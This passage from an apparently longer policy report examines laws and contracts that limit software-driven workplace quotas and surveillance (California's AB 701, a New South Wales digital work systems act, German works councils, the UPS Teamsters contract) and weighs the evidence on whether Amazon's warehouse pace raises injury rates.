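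The best reply to the charge of legitimacy is that workers have put disclosure to good use. When Farrar sued Uber for employment rights, the company argued that he ran his own business, and pointed to a week in which he had worked 91 hours and refused 60 per cent of the rides it sent him. Farrar found the document Uber had given him when he joined, which described 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour as productive. He had completed far more. This persuaded him that drivers needed their own data to prove how closely the company controlled them. He and a fellow driver won in Britain's Supreme Court in 2021. Worker Info Exchange has since used data requests to get some drivers their accounts back.

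Dubal accepts all this and thinks the Amsterdam cases may help drivers organise and prove that they are employees. Employers would also use the software whether or not a law required them to disclose it. So her claim that data rights are insufficient is much better supported than the claim that they do harm.

She is too hard on the Platform Work Directive, though. She writes that it doesn't prohibit automated decisions about termination, but Article 10 requires a human to make them. Article 12 forbids platforms to put undue pressure on their employees, the kind of limit on results she favours. She is right that the directive sets few standards for judging when a system does harm.

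Dubal would rather model new laws on the minimum wage, which forbids low pay rather than merely making employers disclose it. She would likewise ban software from setting wages, determining the rules for dismissal or dismissing anyone. Along with the practices Dubal describes, the ban on setting wages would outlaw useful ones in some industries, such as the automatic bonuses that draw drivers to places where passengers are waiting.

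### California's limits on quotas

Dubal cites California's AB 701, which legislators passed in 2021 with Amazon's warehouses in mind, as an example of a better law. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across warehouses in the state.

The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty. The packer would learn on joining what her quota is, what counts as a failed shift and how many failed shifts lead to dismissal. The employer can't punish a worker for missing a quota it hasn't disclosed.

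The act also bars employers from enforcing a quota that prevents a worker from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. Toilet time includes a reasonable walk there and back, and time spent complying with safety law counts as productive.

Even with these limits, the packer would have failed her shift on 3 March. Her 35 minutes off task were nine for the toilet, 12 for a talkative supervisor and 14 for the jam. Excluding the toilet break brings her time off task down to 26 minutes, which is within the limit, but raises her rate only from 90 boxes an hour to about 91.5. If she had to stand clear of the jammed conveyor for safety reasons, those 14 minutes should be excluded too, which would raise her rate to 94. She would still be one box an hour short of the 95 she needs to pass, because the act doesn't protect the time she lost to her supervisor.

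Her employer could also dispute the nine minutes. The act forbids quotas that prevent toilet visits, and the company might argue that she could have gone and made up the time by packing faster. Her lawyer would reply that a quota does prevent her from going if she is punished for it. How useful the act is in practice depends heavily on which of them is right.

A worker who believes a quota made her lose a break or violate a safety rule can ask for a description of the quota and the last 90 days of her own speed data. The employer has 21 days to supply them. SB 947 entitles her only to a description of her data.

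Under AB 701, if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her first request for data in a calendar year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to disprove it. Suppose the packer asks for her data on 1 May, after her final warning, and the employer dismisses her on 9 June, 39 days later. The presumption applies. The employer would answer that it would have dismissed her anyway for packing 93 boxes an hour. She could then ask whether it had dismissed everyone else with the same record.

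The act bars quotas that violate safety law but does not set a maximum speed, and no Californian safety rule specifies a maximum number of boxes per hour. A worker or an inspector therefore has to connect a particular quota to a particular violation, which is far harder than showing that the employer never wrote the quota down.

Several states have copied the law. Context's *Amazon and other U.S. companies in crosshairs on warehouse safety* lists New York, Washington, Oregon and Minnesota. Minnesota also requires its labour department to investigate warehouses whose injury rates are at least 30 per cent above their industry's average. A 2024 New York law also requires large warehouse employers to look for tasks likely to strain workers' bodies and reduce the risk.

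Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal version in 2024 that would also stop employers from enforcing standards that regulators found unsafe. The US Chamber of Commerce called it "intrusive micromanagement". Its vice-president for workplace policy, Marc Freedman, told Context that warehouses already try to keep workers safe, and that consumers could end up paying for the new rules. He may be right about the cost. But a company doesn't bear the full cost of a worker's injured wrist, so it has a reason to set a faster pace than it would if it did.

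### Fines, but for missing paperwork

California's labour commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, contacted more than 1,000 employers about AB 701 and gave those breaking it a chance to comply. She said Amazon "declined to engage". In May 2024 she fined the company $4.7 million over its warehouse in Moreno Valley and $1.2 million over another in Redlands, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers over about six months, so the fines come to roughly $2,000 per worker.

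Amazon appealed and was still awaiting a hearing when KQED reported the fines that June, so it had not paid the $5.9 million the commissioner demanded.

García-Brower rejected Amazon's defence that it has no fixed quotas and called its practice of comparing workers with their colleagues "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent. Amazon told Context that the comparison protects workers from things they can't control, such as a change in the mix of goods. This is a fair point when a slow day affects the whole building, but the comparison doesn't help a packer whose conveyor jams while everyone else's keeps running.

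The legal difficulty is that Amazon can't tell a worker her target in advance if it depends on how fast her colleagues work that week. Amazon could still disclose the formula, the previous week's threshold and the penalty. If a hearing officer or court accepts that a relative standard is not a quota, any warehouse could escape AB 701 by switching from a fixed number to a ranking. Workers would then lose the act's protection under the kind of system Dubal thinks is worse for them.

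California has also fined the discount retailer Dollar General and the food distributor Sysco, according to Context. Minnesota cited Amazon in June 2024 for failing to provide a written quota and for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards, and Amazon contested that citation too.

California's case against Amazon was about missing quota descriptions, not whether the quotas were too fast. So regulators have most visibly used AB 701 to enforce disclosure, which Dubal considers an inadequate remedy. But after the fines, Mindy Acevedo, a lawyer at the Warehouse Worker Resource Center who helped workers complain, asked KQED how anyone can trust that a company's quotas are safe if it won't even comply with the rule on notices.

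No published study appears to have measured whether AB 701 or any of its successors reduced injuries. Researchers could compare warehouses in states that adopted such laws with similar warehouses elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect, but this would be hard to do well. Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that a change in its national policy could hide the effect of a state law, and AB 701 took effect while the company was still adjusting its rules after the pandemic. If employers ignored the law, researchers who found no effect would also learn little about what compliance could achieve.

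### A duty to keep the workload safe

New South Wales, Australia, took a different approach in February 2026, when its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act. Parliament left the government to choose when the act takes effect. The act adds to the general duty every Australian business already has to protect its workers' health and safety.

A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that a digital work system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The definition covers algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and ordinary software, so a company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its program is too simple. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must consider whether this results in excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or discrimination.

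Before anyone was injured, the packer's employer would have to ask whether people can pack a box every 36 seconds for nine hours without hurting themselves. Having a manager carefully review every dismissal would not satisfy this duty, and neither would posting the quota on the wall. Australian safety law also protects contractors, including self-employed couriers, whereas AB 701 protects only warehouse employees.

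The act also lets union officials who hold a safety permit require a business to help them inspect the relevant system if they suspect a violation. Business groups strongly opposed this power because they feared for their confidential data and software. But without it, a union that suspected a dangerous quota might have to infer the rule from workers' accounts of their shifts.

The law's weakness is that it doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable" numerically. Under the "reasonably practicable" standard, a business can also reject a safer system because of its cost, but only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Inspectors and courts will have to work out what these terms mean for a warehouse, a call centre and a delivery app. A fixed speed limit would be easier to enforce, but no single limit would suit both workers who pack paperbacks and those who pack paint.

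### A say before the software arrives

Workers who do the job may be better able than inspectors to judge whether a pace is reasonable. They can also object before anyone gets hurt, if they have the power to make the company listen.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two can't agree, a conciliation board decides. At one German telecom company, the council used its position to win agreements that require managers to consult it before buying a new system and to set out their plans for digital technology two years ahead.

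Americans have nothing comparable, and American employers are far more likely to use software to sanction workers. In the OECD's survey of managers, 67 per cent of US firms did so, against 4 per cent in Europe, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). In the headline, Stan attributes the gap to the law, which is plausible, but the survey can't show which law matters. European employers also need a good reason to dismiss people, which makes automatic penalties less useful to them whether or not a works council objects.

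There is some evidence that giving workers influence reduces the harm. TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, cites Nordic research in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. The research found that algorithmic management had a less harmful effect on workers' stress and job satisfaction when they had substantial influence over company decisions. TUAC has an interest in this conclusion, and workplaces that give their staff influence may also treat them better in other ways. The report also notes that 63 per cent of firms in the OECD survey claimed to consult workers but mostly consulted managers.

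The OECD has tried to test consultation more directly. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed how to design the system, and agreed on designs that they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

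This is encouraging but modest evidence. Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as having found that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality", but Milanez reports only that participants judged that it would. Nobody ran the agreed designs in a working factory for a year and counted output or injuries. Milanez also calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The German setting matters particularly, because a manager who needs the works council's agreement has a reason to compromise that most American managers lack.

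Consultation can also miss the problem. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied algorithmic management in a conventional workplace where managers weren't trying to build a surveillance system. Workers still lost power, because knowledge of how the work was done became concentrated at the centre. A council that considered only privacy could approve such a system and discover too late that workers had lost control over their own work.

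American employers must bargain with unions over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but the Roosevelt Institute paper notes that neither the Supreme Court nor the federal labour board has decided whether this duty covers management software in general. In 1981 the court held that employers need not bargain over some business decisions unless the benefit to bargaining outweighs the burden on the business, and it left automation to be judged case by case. Spangler argues that a union's right to bargain is incomplete if it can negotiate when a shift starts but not the program that assigns the shifts.

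She suggests that unions start with what the privacy rules already give them. One worker's disclosure shows only how the software treated that person, but if 10,000 workers file requests, their union can look for patterns and use them in bargaining. She would then seek a joint committee with access to the employer's risk assessments, quarterly figures on the software's decisions, and the results of appeals. This is a sensible plan for a large union, but only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most of those who could file requests have nobody to collect the answers.

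### The UPS contract

The delivery company UPS has vans that record where they go, how long they stop and whether the driver is wearing a seat belt, and its drivers carry handheld computers that log each delivery. A strong union, the Teamsters, has obtained restrictions on what UPS can do with these records through a national contract that covers some 340,000 workers.

UPS can't dismiss a driver on tracking data alone unless he has been dishonest. For any other offence that warrants dismissal, it must confirm the violation by direct observation or other evidence. It also can't use the data to discipline a driver for taking too much personal time. Under a clause like this, the packer's scanner record could not have supported her final warning for 31 minutes off task.

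The rule on dismissal resembles SB 947's duty to corroborate but is stricter, because a UPS manager can't use the tracking data to corroborate itself. Drivers can also enforce the rule through the union's grievance procedure, without waiting for a state official to take up their case. It is hard to tell how many jobs the rule has saved, since the contract separately protects drivers from dismissal without good cause.

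The contract also lets drivers who sign up for the protection file a grievance if UPS repeatedly gives them routes that take more than nine and a half hours a day. This limits the length of the day but not the pace, so a dispatcher with good routing software can still fit more stops into the same hours.

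## Do software-set quotas raise injury rates in warehouses?

Limiting the pace of work by contract or law requires evidence that pace hurts people, and most of that evidence comes from warehouses. Large American warehouses must report their injuries to the government every year. Amazon, which employs about two in five of the country's warehouse workers, has also studied internally whether pace causes injuries.

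Faster repetitive work probably causes more strains. It is much less clear how large the effect is, or whether the threat of discipline and the use of software add to it, because Amazon has usually changed several things at once.

### How a fast pace can injure someone

Amazon reports that more than half of its recordable injuries are musculoskeletal disorders, which are strains and sprains from repeated motion, awkward postures or heavy lifting. Each lift puts a small load on muscles, tendons and spinal discs, and the body repairs minor damage during rest. Heavier loads, more lifts or too little recovery time make injury more likely.

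Recovery time can shrink faster than the pace rises. Suppose the packer needs 30 seconds of movement for each box. At 90 boxes an hour, she starts one every 40 seconds and rests for ten. At her quota of 100, she starts one every 36 seconds and rests for six, so she packs 11 per cent more boxes with 40 per cent less rest between them.

Workers with a quota to meet may save time by working less safely. Workers interviewed for the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) said they skipped ladders and lifted heavy items alone to keep up. One in Florida said the expected rate stayed at 300 items an hour during record heat.

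Pace is only one part of the physical load, so packing heavy cans of paint slowly may hurt someone more than packing paperbacks quickly. A quota can cause injuries through speed only if it makes people work faster than they otherwise would. For example, a quota of 50 boxes an hour wouldn't speed up a packer who comfortably manages 90.

### Calculating an injury rate

The US government calculates injury rates as the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. It multiplies the number of injuries by 200,000, which is the total hours 100 people would work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, and divides by the hours everyone actually worked.

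The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, applies this formula to Amazon's federal filings. According to its May 2025 report, *Failure to Deliver*, Amazon recorded 39,062 injuries and illnesses at its warehouses and delivery sites in 2024. Staff at these sites worked the equivalent of 649,293 full-time jobs, or about 1.3 billion hours.

39,062 × 200,000 ÷ 1,298,586,000 = 6.0

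Dividing the same cases by the average number of people on the payroll, 819,757, would give only 4.8 per 100. The formula uses hours because someone who works 20 hours a week has half as much time to get hurt as someone who works 40.

The serious injury rate includes only injuries that lead to days away from work or to restricted or transferred duties. Amazon had 36,694 of these in 2024, a rate of 5.7.

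### Amazon's record

The coalition's figures for all of Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites divide recordable injuries into three kinds. Lost-time injuries keep workers at home, light-duty injuries move them to restricted or different work, and other recordable injuries need more than first aid but lead to neither time off nor a change in work.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | All recordable | Lost-time | Light-duty | Other |
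|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 2021 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Nobody seriously disputes the injury totals, but there is disagreement about what to compare them with. Amazon's own safety report gave the same warehouse injury rate for 2022 as the coalition did, according to Claims Journal (2023).

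Amazon measures its progress from 2019, when the injury rate at its warehouses was unusually high, at 9.0. By 2023 the rate had fallen to 6.5, a drop of more than a quarter. But the 2019 rate was 24 per cent higher than the 2017 rate, as the Senate committee points out, and between 2017 and 2023 the rate fell by only about 10 per cent. The coalition measures from 2020, when injuries fell sharply during the pandemic, so its figures show a drop of only 9 per cent by 2024.

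Amazon reports that its recordable rate in US warehousing fell by 16 per cent in 2025 and was 39 per cent lower than in 2019. The first figure would put the rate at about 5.2, based on the coalition's 2024 rate of 6.2 for Amazon's warehouses, and the second at about 5.5, based on the committee's 2019 rate. The rate at US sites that Amazon classes as courier services fell by 19 per cent in 2025. Together, these results imply an overall rate of roughly 5. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, which by the coalition's count meant reaching 3.3.

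The latest comparison with other companies covers 2024 and comes from a May 2025 report by the Strategic Organizing Center, which still listed it as its most recent in July 2026. Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.7 at other warehouses. The rates for serious injuries were 5.9 and 3.0. If the recordable rate at other warehouses did not change in 2025, Amazon's would still have been 40 to 50 per cent higher.

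### How both sides can cite the same filings

Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with those that have at least 1,000 employees. In 2023 such warehouses averaged 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 4.8 for warehouses of all sizes. Amazon defends this choice by saying that the buildings in the comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But only 168 of its 419 warehouses had 1,000 or more, by the Senate committee's count. Amazon also employed nearly 80 per cent of the workers in American warehouses of that size, so the average it chose largely reflected its own injury rate.

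Industry codes also affect injury comparisons. In its 2021 filing, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehousing code to the one for couriers and express delivery, though the coalition says the work there had not noticeably changed. Amazon now says its courier sites had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, well below the industry's 9.7. But couriers such as UPS employ their own drivers, who climb in and out of vans with parcels all day, while most of Amazon's drivers work for contractors, whose injuries aren't included in Amazon's rate. Amazon makes a similar complaint about the warehouse comparison, telling The Nation (2024) that its competitors report injuries under different codes.

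The split between lost-time and light-duty injuries makes the largest difference. Suppose a doctor tells the packer not to lift anything for three weeks because of a strained wrist. She counts as a light-duty case if her employer has a seated job for her, and as a lost-time case if she has to stay home. An employer can therefore reduce its lost-time rate by creating more seated jobs, without preventing any injuries.

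Amazon calls lost-time injuries "the most serious" and highlights their decline. They fell by more than half between 2020 and 2024, but light-duty injuries rose, and the serious injury rate, which includes both, only fell from 5.9 to 5.7. In 2024, Amazon's warehouses had fewer lost-time injuries than other companies' warehouses (1.0 per 100 workers against at least 1.3) but three times as many light-duty injuries (4.9 against 1.6). Amazon told The Nation that the categories are "subjective", which is partly true and is a good reason to add them together.

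Workers may well prefer light duty to sitting at home, and the number of days affected offers some support for Amazon's claim of progress. Days of absence and restricted work combined fell from 3.4 per full-time job at Amazon in 2020 to 2.9 in 2024. That 13 per cent fall is far smaller than the fall in lost-time injuries.

All these rates leave out injuries that need only first aid, and Amazon has first-aid staff in many of its warehouses. The Senate committee alleges that these staff delay sending workers to outside doctors, which keeps some injuries off the record. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. A survey reported by Day (2023) avoided company records by asking workers directly, and 41 per cent said they had been injured at an Amazon warehouse. That figure covers each person's whole time with the company, so it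 can't be compared with an annual rate.

Even a fair comparison of injury rates at Amazon and other warehouses would not show that quotas cause the gap, because the warehouses may also differ in their goods, their staff turnover and how carefully they record injuries. A better test is whether Amazon's own injury rates change when the pressure to work fast changes.

### Project Soteria and the pause in discipline

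In spring 2020, injuries at Amazon's warehouses suddenly fell to about 40 per cent below the previous year's level, on an internal count that includes minor cases. Amazon started Project Soteria to find out why. Its analysts tested 42 possible causes, including orders, staffing, the weight people lifted and disciplinary warnings, using more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

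The pandemic changed many things at Amazon within a few weeks. The company stopped monitoring workers' rates in early March and stopped warning them about slow work about two weeks later. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the beginning of May. The scanners recorded more idle time, and the analysts suggested that workers were using it to break up long periods of fast work.

Soteria found that injuries were most strongly related to the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight each lifted. It also concluded that pausing the warnings had helped reduce injuries. The Senate committee's account of the project gives no figure for how much of the reduction came from the pause.

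At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly, and more than doubled after a second or final one. The analysts attributed this to stress and the fear of being fired. But a worker whose shoulder already hurts will slow down and may get a warning, then report the injury only when she can no longer bear the pain. The warning would then come before the recorded injury without causing it.

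The results on time off have a similar problem. Soteria estimated that every 15 additional hours of flexible leave reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent, and that cutting unpaid leave from 40 hours to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25 per cent. Rest probably does prevent some injuries, but leave may also affect whether workers report them. A picker with a sore back can use leave to go home without telling anyone, but one with no leave has to report the injury to get time off.

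The analysts asked to keep the pause in discipline while they continued their research. Senior managers refused, and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". The Soteria team then suggested automatically warning the slowest 3 per cent of workers instead of the slowest 5. Amazon made this change when it resumed disciplining workers for being too slow in October 2020, but has since gone back to 5 per cent.

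Soteria also began to calculate how much faster people could work without more of them getting hurt. It estimated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 if Amazon made several other changes, including full staffing, more than 600 per cent more unpaid time off and a dramatic increase in warnings. The increase in warnings is hard to reconcile with the finding that warnings raise the risk of injury, which is a reason to distrust at least one of the two results.

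A trial at a warehouse in Washington State is more informative because Amazon changed the work deliberately. Between April and June 2021, pickers there spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300 by the end. A three-month trial at one site can't prove much, since injuries in a single building vary by chance. But the result suggests that using the same muscles all day may matter as much as speed, and that Amazon might not have to sacrifice output to reduce injuries.

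### Amazon's case against Soteria

Soteria, an internal Amazon team, proposed slowing the robots that bring shelves to workers, leaving 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf arrived. Economists and scientists from another internal team, Core AI, then reviewed the work in 2022. Amazon repeats their criticism that Soteria was "analytically unsound" and says it never used the findings.

Core AI analysed data from May 2020 to March 2022 and found that faster workers were hurt less often. People who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers had more "frailty", meaning a greater underlying likelihood of injury, and that these workers also tended to be slow. It recommended against trying out the slower robots, and Amazon dropped the plan.

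Speeding up may be unsafe even though fast workers get hurt less. Someone who can pick 250 items an hour may be fitter or more experienced than someone who can pick 100, or may have lighter items to pick. Injuries also slow workers down. A man in Pennsylvania told the Senate committee that he could pick 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder and only 55 several months later. He would appear in Core AI's data as a slow worker with an injury.

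Core AI admitted that it could not follow individual workers over time, so it could not rule this out. It also lacked data on the rates Amazon expected, and acknowledged that workers facing a high target might "rush to complete work" and get hurt more often. Its analysis therefore provides very little evidence about quotas. Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist on the team, later testified that Soteria had failed to account for other explanations of its results. That criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to his own team's study.

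Another Amazon team compared injuries and productivity between January 2017 and April 2022. It found a strong correlation at warehouses where robots help handle small items, but little or none at several other kinds of site. The team could not explain the difference. Speed may affect injuries most where people stand in one place and repeat a single movement, as they do beside the robots.

Amazon's most general argument is that its deliveries became faster over five years while its injury rates fell. This is a fair reply to the claim that fast delivery inevitably injures workers. But Amazon says it sped up deliveries by storing goods closer to customers and removing steps along the way, and that the gain "doesn't come from pushing people harder." If so, the trend doesn't show whether pushing workers harder raises injury rates.

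### Project Elderwand's limit

Around 2021, a third project, Elderwand, estimated how many items someone could pick in a ten-hour shift before the cumulative strain on the lower back became excessive. The estimate was 1,940, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers at the robotic warehouses averaged 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

The Senate committee reports Elderwand's estimate that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it appears to assume that risk falls in exact proportion to the number of picks. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1 per cent.

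Elderwand also found that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent for every additional 100 items. If this is a relative increase, keeping to the limit has a much smaller benefit than the other estimate implies. The average picker was 458 items over the limit, so keeping to it would reduce the risk by only about 3 or 4 per cent. The two estimates may concern different injuries, but a company would want to know which is right before deciding whether to slow down thousands of people.

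The team proposed enforcing the limit through software that already suggested a 30-second break every hour. If someone picked too fast, the software would stop assigning her work until she had rested. Amazon says a pilot "showed that the intervention was ineffective", and the company never imposed the limit.

The pilot failed because the way the software checked people's work meant it "was not able to enforce the upper limits", according to testimony that Amazon's lawyers cited to the committee. Elderwand's plan had also warned that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. So Amazon learned that this program did not hold pickers to 1,940 items, but not whether 1,940 items is safer than 2,398. It could have tested that by lowering the expected rate.

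### Robots

The best independent evidence on pace comes from a study of robots. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. They used data from more than 140 sites between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

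George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* defines severe injuries as those that cause someone to miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strains that often lead to light duty. "Severe" therefore means roughly the same as "lost-time" in the filings and is narrower than "serious" in the coalition's figures.

This helps explain why earlier reports sounded so different. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) says that journalists at Reveal found injury rates 50 per cent higher at Amazon's robotic sites. Amazon disputed which injuries the journalists had counted as serious. If a count combines broken bones with strained wrists, a large increase in strains can hide a fall in fractures.

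Reveal's comparison also could not show that robots were responsible, because Amazon may have put them in newer or busier buildings. To reduce this problem, Burtch and his colleagues used a triple-difference design, which measures how the gap between two groups changes when other conditions change. For example, suppose a traditional site has five injuries in a quiet month and six in a busy one, while a robotic site has seven and ten. Fixed differences between the sites, such as their age or managers, may explain why the robotic site always has more injuries, but they can't explain why the gap grows from two injuries to four.

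The researchers found that minor injuries at robotic sites rose most during busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as more repetitive but less exhausting, because they no longer walked for miles or lifted as much. Some said they had to pick two or three times as many items an hour as workers at traditional sites. The researchers attribute the rise in minor injuries at least partly to this faster pace.

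Whether an injury counts as severe depends partly on whether the employer has light work to offer, which creates some uncertainty. Suppose a traditional site has four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers. By the study's percentages, a robotic site would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. If light duty were just easier to arrange at robotic sites, that could account for 1.6 of the 3.1 additional non-severe injuries, but the other 1.5 would still need an explanation.

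The evidence on pace is also indirect. Busy periods bring overtime and inexperienced temporary staff as well as faster work, and people who post about their jobs online may not be typical. Still, it is better evidence than Amazon's internal studies, because the researchers had no stake in the company and the effects are large. It also suggests that the robots prevent some of the worst injuries, a point in Amazon's favor that its critics often leave out.

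### Regulators' attempts to prove that pace is a hazard

Washington State tried to establish in law a link between work pace and injury. Its labour department issued four citations against Amazon warehouses in 2021 and 2022. One concerned a site in DuPont that had once reported 23.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, the highest rate of any Amazon warehouse, according to Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee. In a passage quoted in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, the department found "a direct connection" between how Amazon monitors and disciplines its employees and their musculoskeletal disorders.

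Amazon appealed. After six weeks of testimony from employees, ergonomists and other experts, some of it about Soteria, a judge threw out the citations in July 2024, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. A further decision that October upheld the ruling. The state said it planned to appeal again.

This ruling counts significantly against the claim that Amazon's quotas injure people, because both sides could question each other's experts. But the department had to prove its case about particular workplaces, and its failure to do so doesn't establish that the pace was safe. The judge was also not asked to estimate how many injuries a slower pace would prevent, which a legislator would want to know.

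Congress also made federal regulation harder when it repealed the national ergonomics standard in 2001. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) now has to rely on an employer's general duty to keep its workplace free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA has told several Amazon warehouses that they could reduce strain by cutting repetitions and adding breaks.

In December 2024, Amazon and the US Labor Department settled federal ergonomics cases at ten sites. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to adopt measures across the company, such as assessing ergonomic risks and improving workstations. The settlement set no maximum work speed. It could still prevent injuries, since a picker who no longer has to reach above her shoulder can work at the same rate with less strain. But if Amazon's injuries continue to fall, it will be hard to tell whether better workstations or changes to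 its quotas caused the decline.

### Speed, robots, discipline and software

These causes are easy to confuse because Amazon's pickers experience them at once. A robot brings the shelf, software times the pick, and a manager may issue a warning if the picker is slow. Legislators need to know which cause to regulate.

The case that speed raises injury rates is the strongest, at least for jobs that consist of one repeated movement. It has a plausible physical mechanism, and the robotics study and Elderwand's injury estimates support it. Injury counts from busy weeks are also consistent with it. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, a third more than the 770 of the week before. However, Amazon's staff also work more hours in such weeks, so the count could rise even if the rate did not. According to the coalition, the internal documents behind the Senate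 HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) showed that injury rates peaked in those weeks as well, which partly answers this objection.

Robots don't have to make people work faster. Amazon could keep the machines, which spare workers long walks and heavy lifting, and leave a pause before each shelf arrives. Soteria proposed this, but Amazon cancelled the trial, so nobody knows how many strains it would have prevented. Banning robots would give up the reduction in severe injuries, when a timer might be enough to fix the pace.

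The evidence on discipline is much weaker. Soteria's finding about the pause in warnings is the only direct support, and the pause coincided with unlimited leave, less monitoring and a pandemic. Discipline also probably does much of its harm by making people work faster. To show a separate effect, a study would have to find more injuries among people who fear being fired than among those working at the same speed without that fear. Such an effect is possible, since a frightened worker may skip using a ladder, but no one has measured it.

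There is almost no evidence on whether software itself raises injury rates. The robotics study can't show the effect of the tracking systems because they covered both traditional and robotic warehouses. More recent research, such as *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), looks at how Amazon's warehouse workers experience tracking and does not measure injuries. A quota of 350 items an hour would strain the same muscles if a foreman enforced it with a stopwatch, although continuous tracking probably makes the quota easier to enforce.

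The same technology can reduce strain. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and store goods between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by 5 per cent on average. Elderwand would have used software to make people rest. A rule aimed at software in general could therefore discourage useful tools without restricting quotas timed by stopwatch. If pace is the danger, a limit on pace should apply however the employer measures it.

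### An experiment that could settle the question

California's AB 701 and similar laws might eventually provide evidence, but a deliberate experiment would be much better. Amazon has enough warehouses to run one. It could choose 60 similar robotic sites and lower the expected picking rate by 15 per cent at half of them, selected by lottery. The other half would get the lower rate a year later.

A second lottery could suspend warnings for slow work at half the sites in each group. That would leave 15 sites with lower quotas, 15 without warnings, 15 with both changes and 15 with neither. If injuries fell only where the quota was lower, speed would be the likely cause. If they also fell where the quota stayed the same but the warnings stopped, the researchers could check the scanner data for whether workers had slowed down. If workers hadn't, the threat of discipline would probably be causing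 injuries by itself.

Someone other than Amazon would have to record the injuries. Otherwise, a site manager who wanted the trial to succeed could send fewer people to a doctor, and workers could use extra leave to recover from injuries they would previously have reported. Independent clinicians could examine the same workers every few months and ask about pain, even if no injury had been reported. They would also need to follow workers who quit, because those with the worst injuries may be the first to leave.

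Sixty sites would probably be enough. If each had 1,500 full-time workers and six recordable injuries per 100 of them, the trial would include about 5,400 injuries in a year. With half the sites on each quota, chance variation in individual injuries would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 per cent. Differences between sites would widen that margin, but the trial could still detect an effect as large as the 19 per cent that Elderwand predicted. It might miss a reduction of 3 or 4 per cent, but it would be useful to know that any reduction was that small. A legislator might then decide that better workstations or job rotation would prevent more injuries than a slower quota.

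Amazon's existing records could also help show whether quotas raise injury rates. The company changed the threshold for automatic warnings from 5 per cent to 3 and back, and it has data on who received warnings, how fast each person worked and who got hurt. An outside researcher with access to all these records could follow the same workers through both changes and compare those near the threshold with colleagues who were never at risk of a warning. Core AI couldn't do this because its data included neither the expected rates nor a way to follow individual workers.

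## Injury and strain among drivers, couriers and other monitored workers

The link between pace and injury in warehouses probably holds on the road as well, where a courier who hurries may hit a car rather than strain a wrist. Pay per mile or per delivery puts as much pressure on drivers and couriers as any quota does. In offices the main worry is stress, but the evidence that monitoring causes it is weaker than the evidence linking pace to injury.

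### Truck drivers and the electronic log

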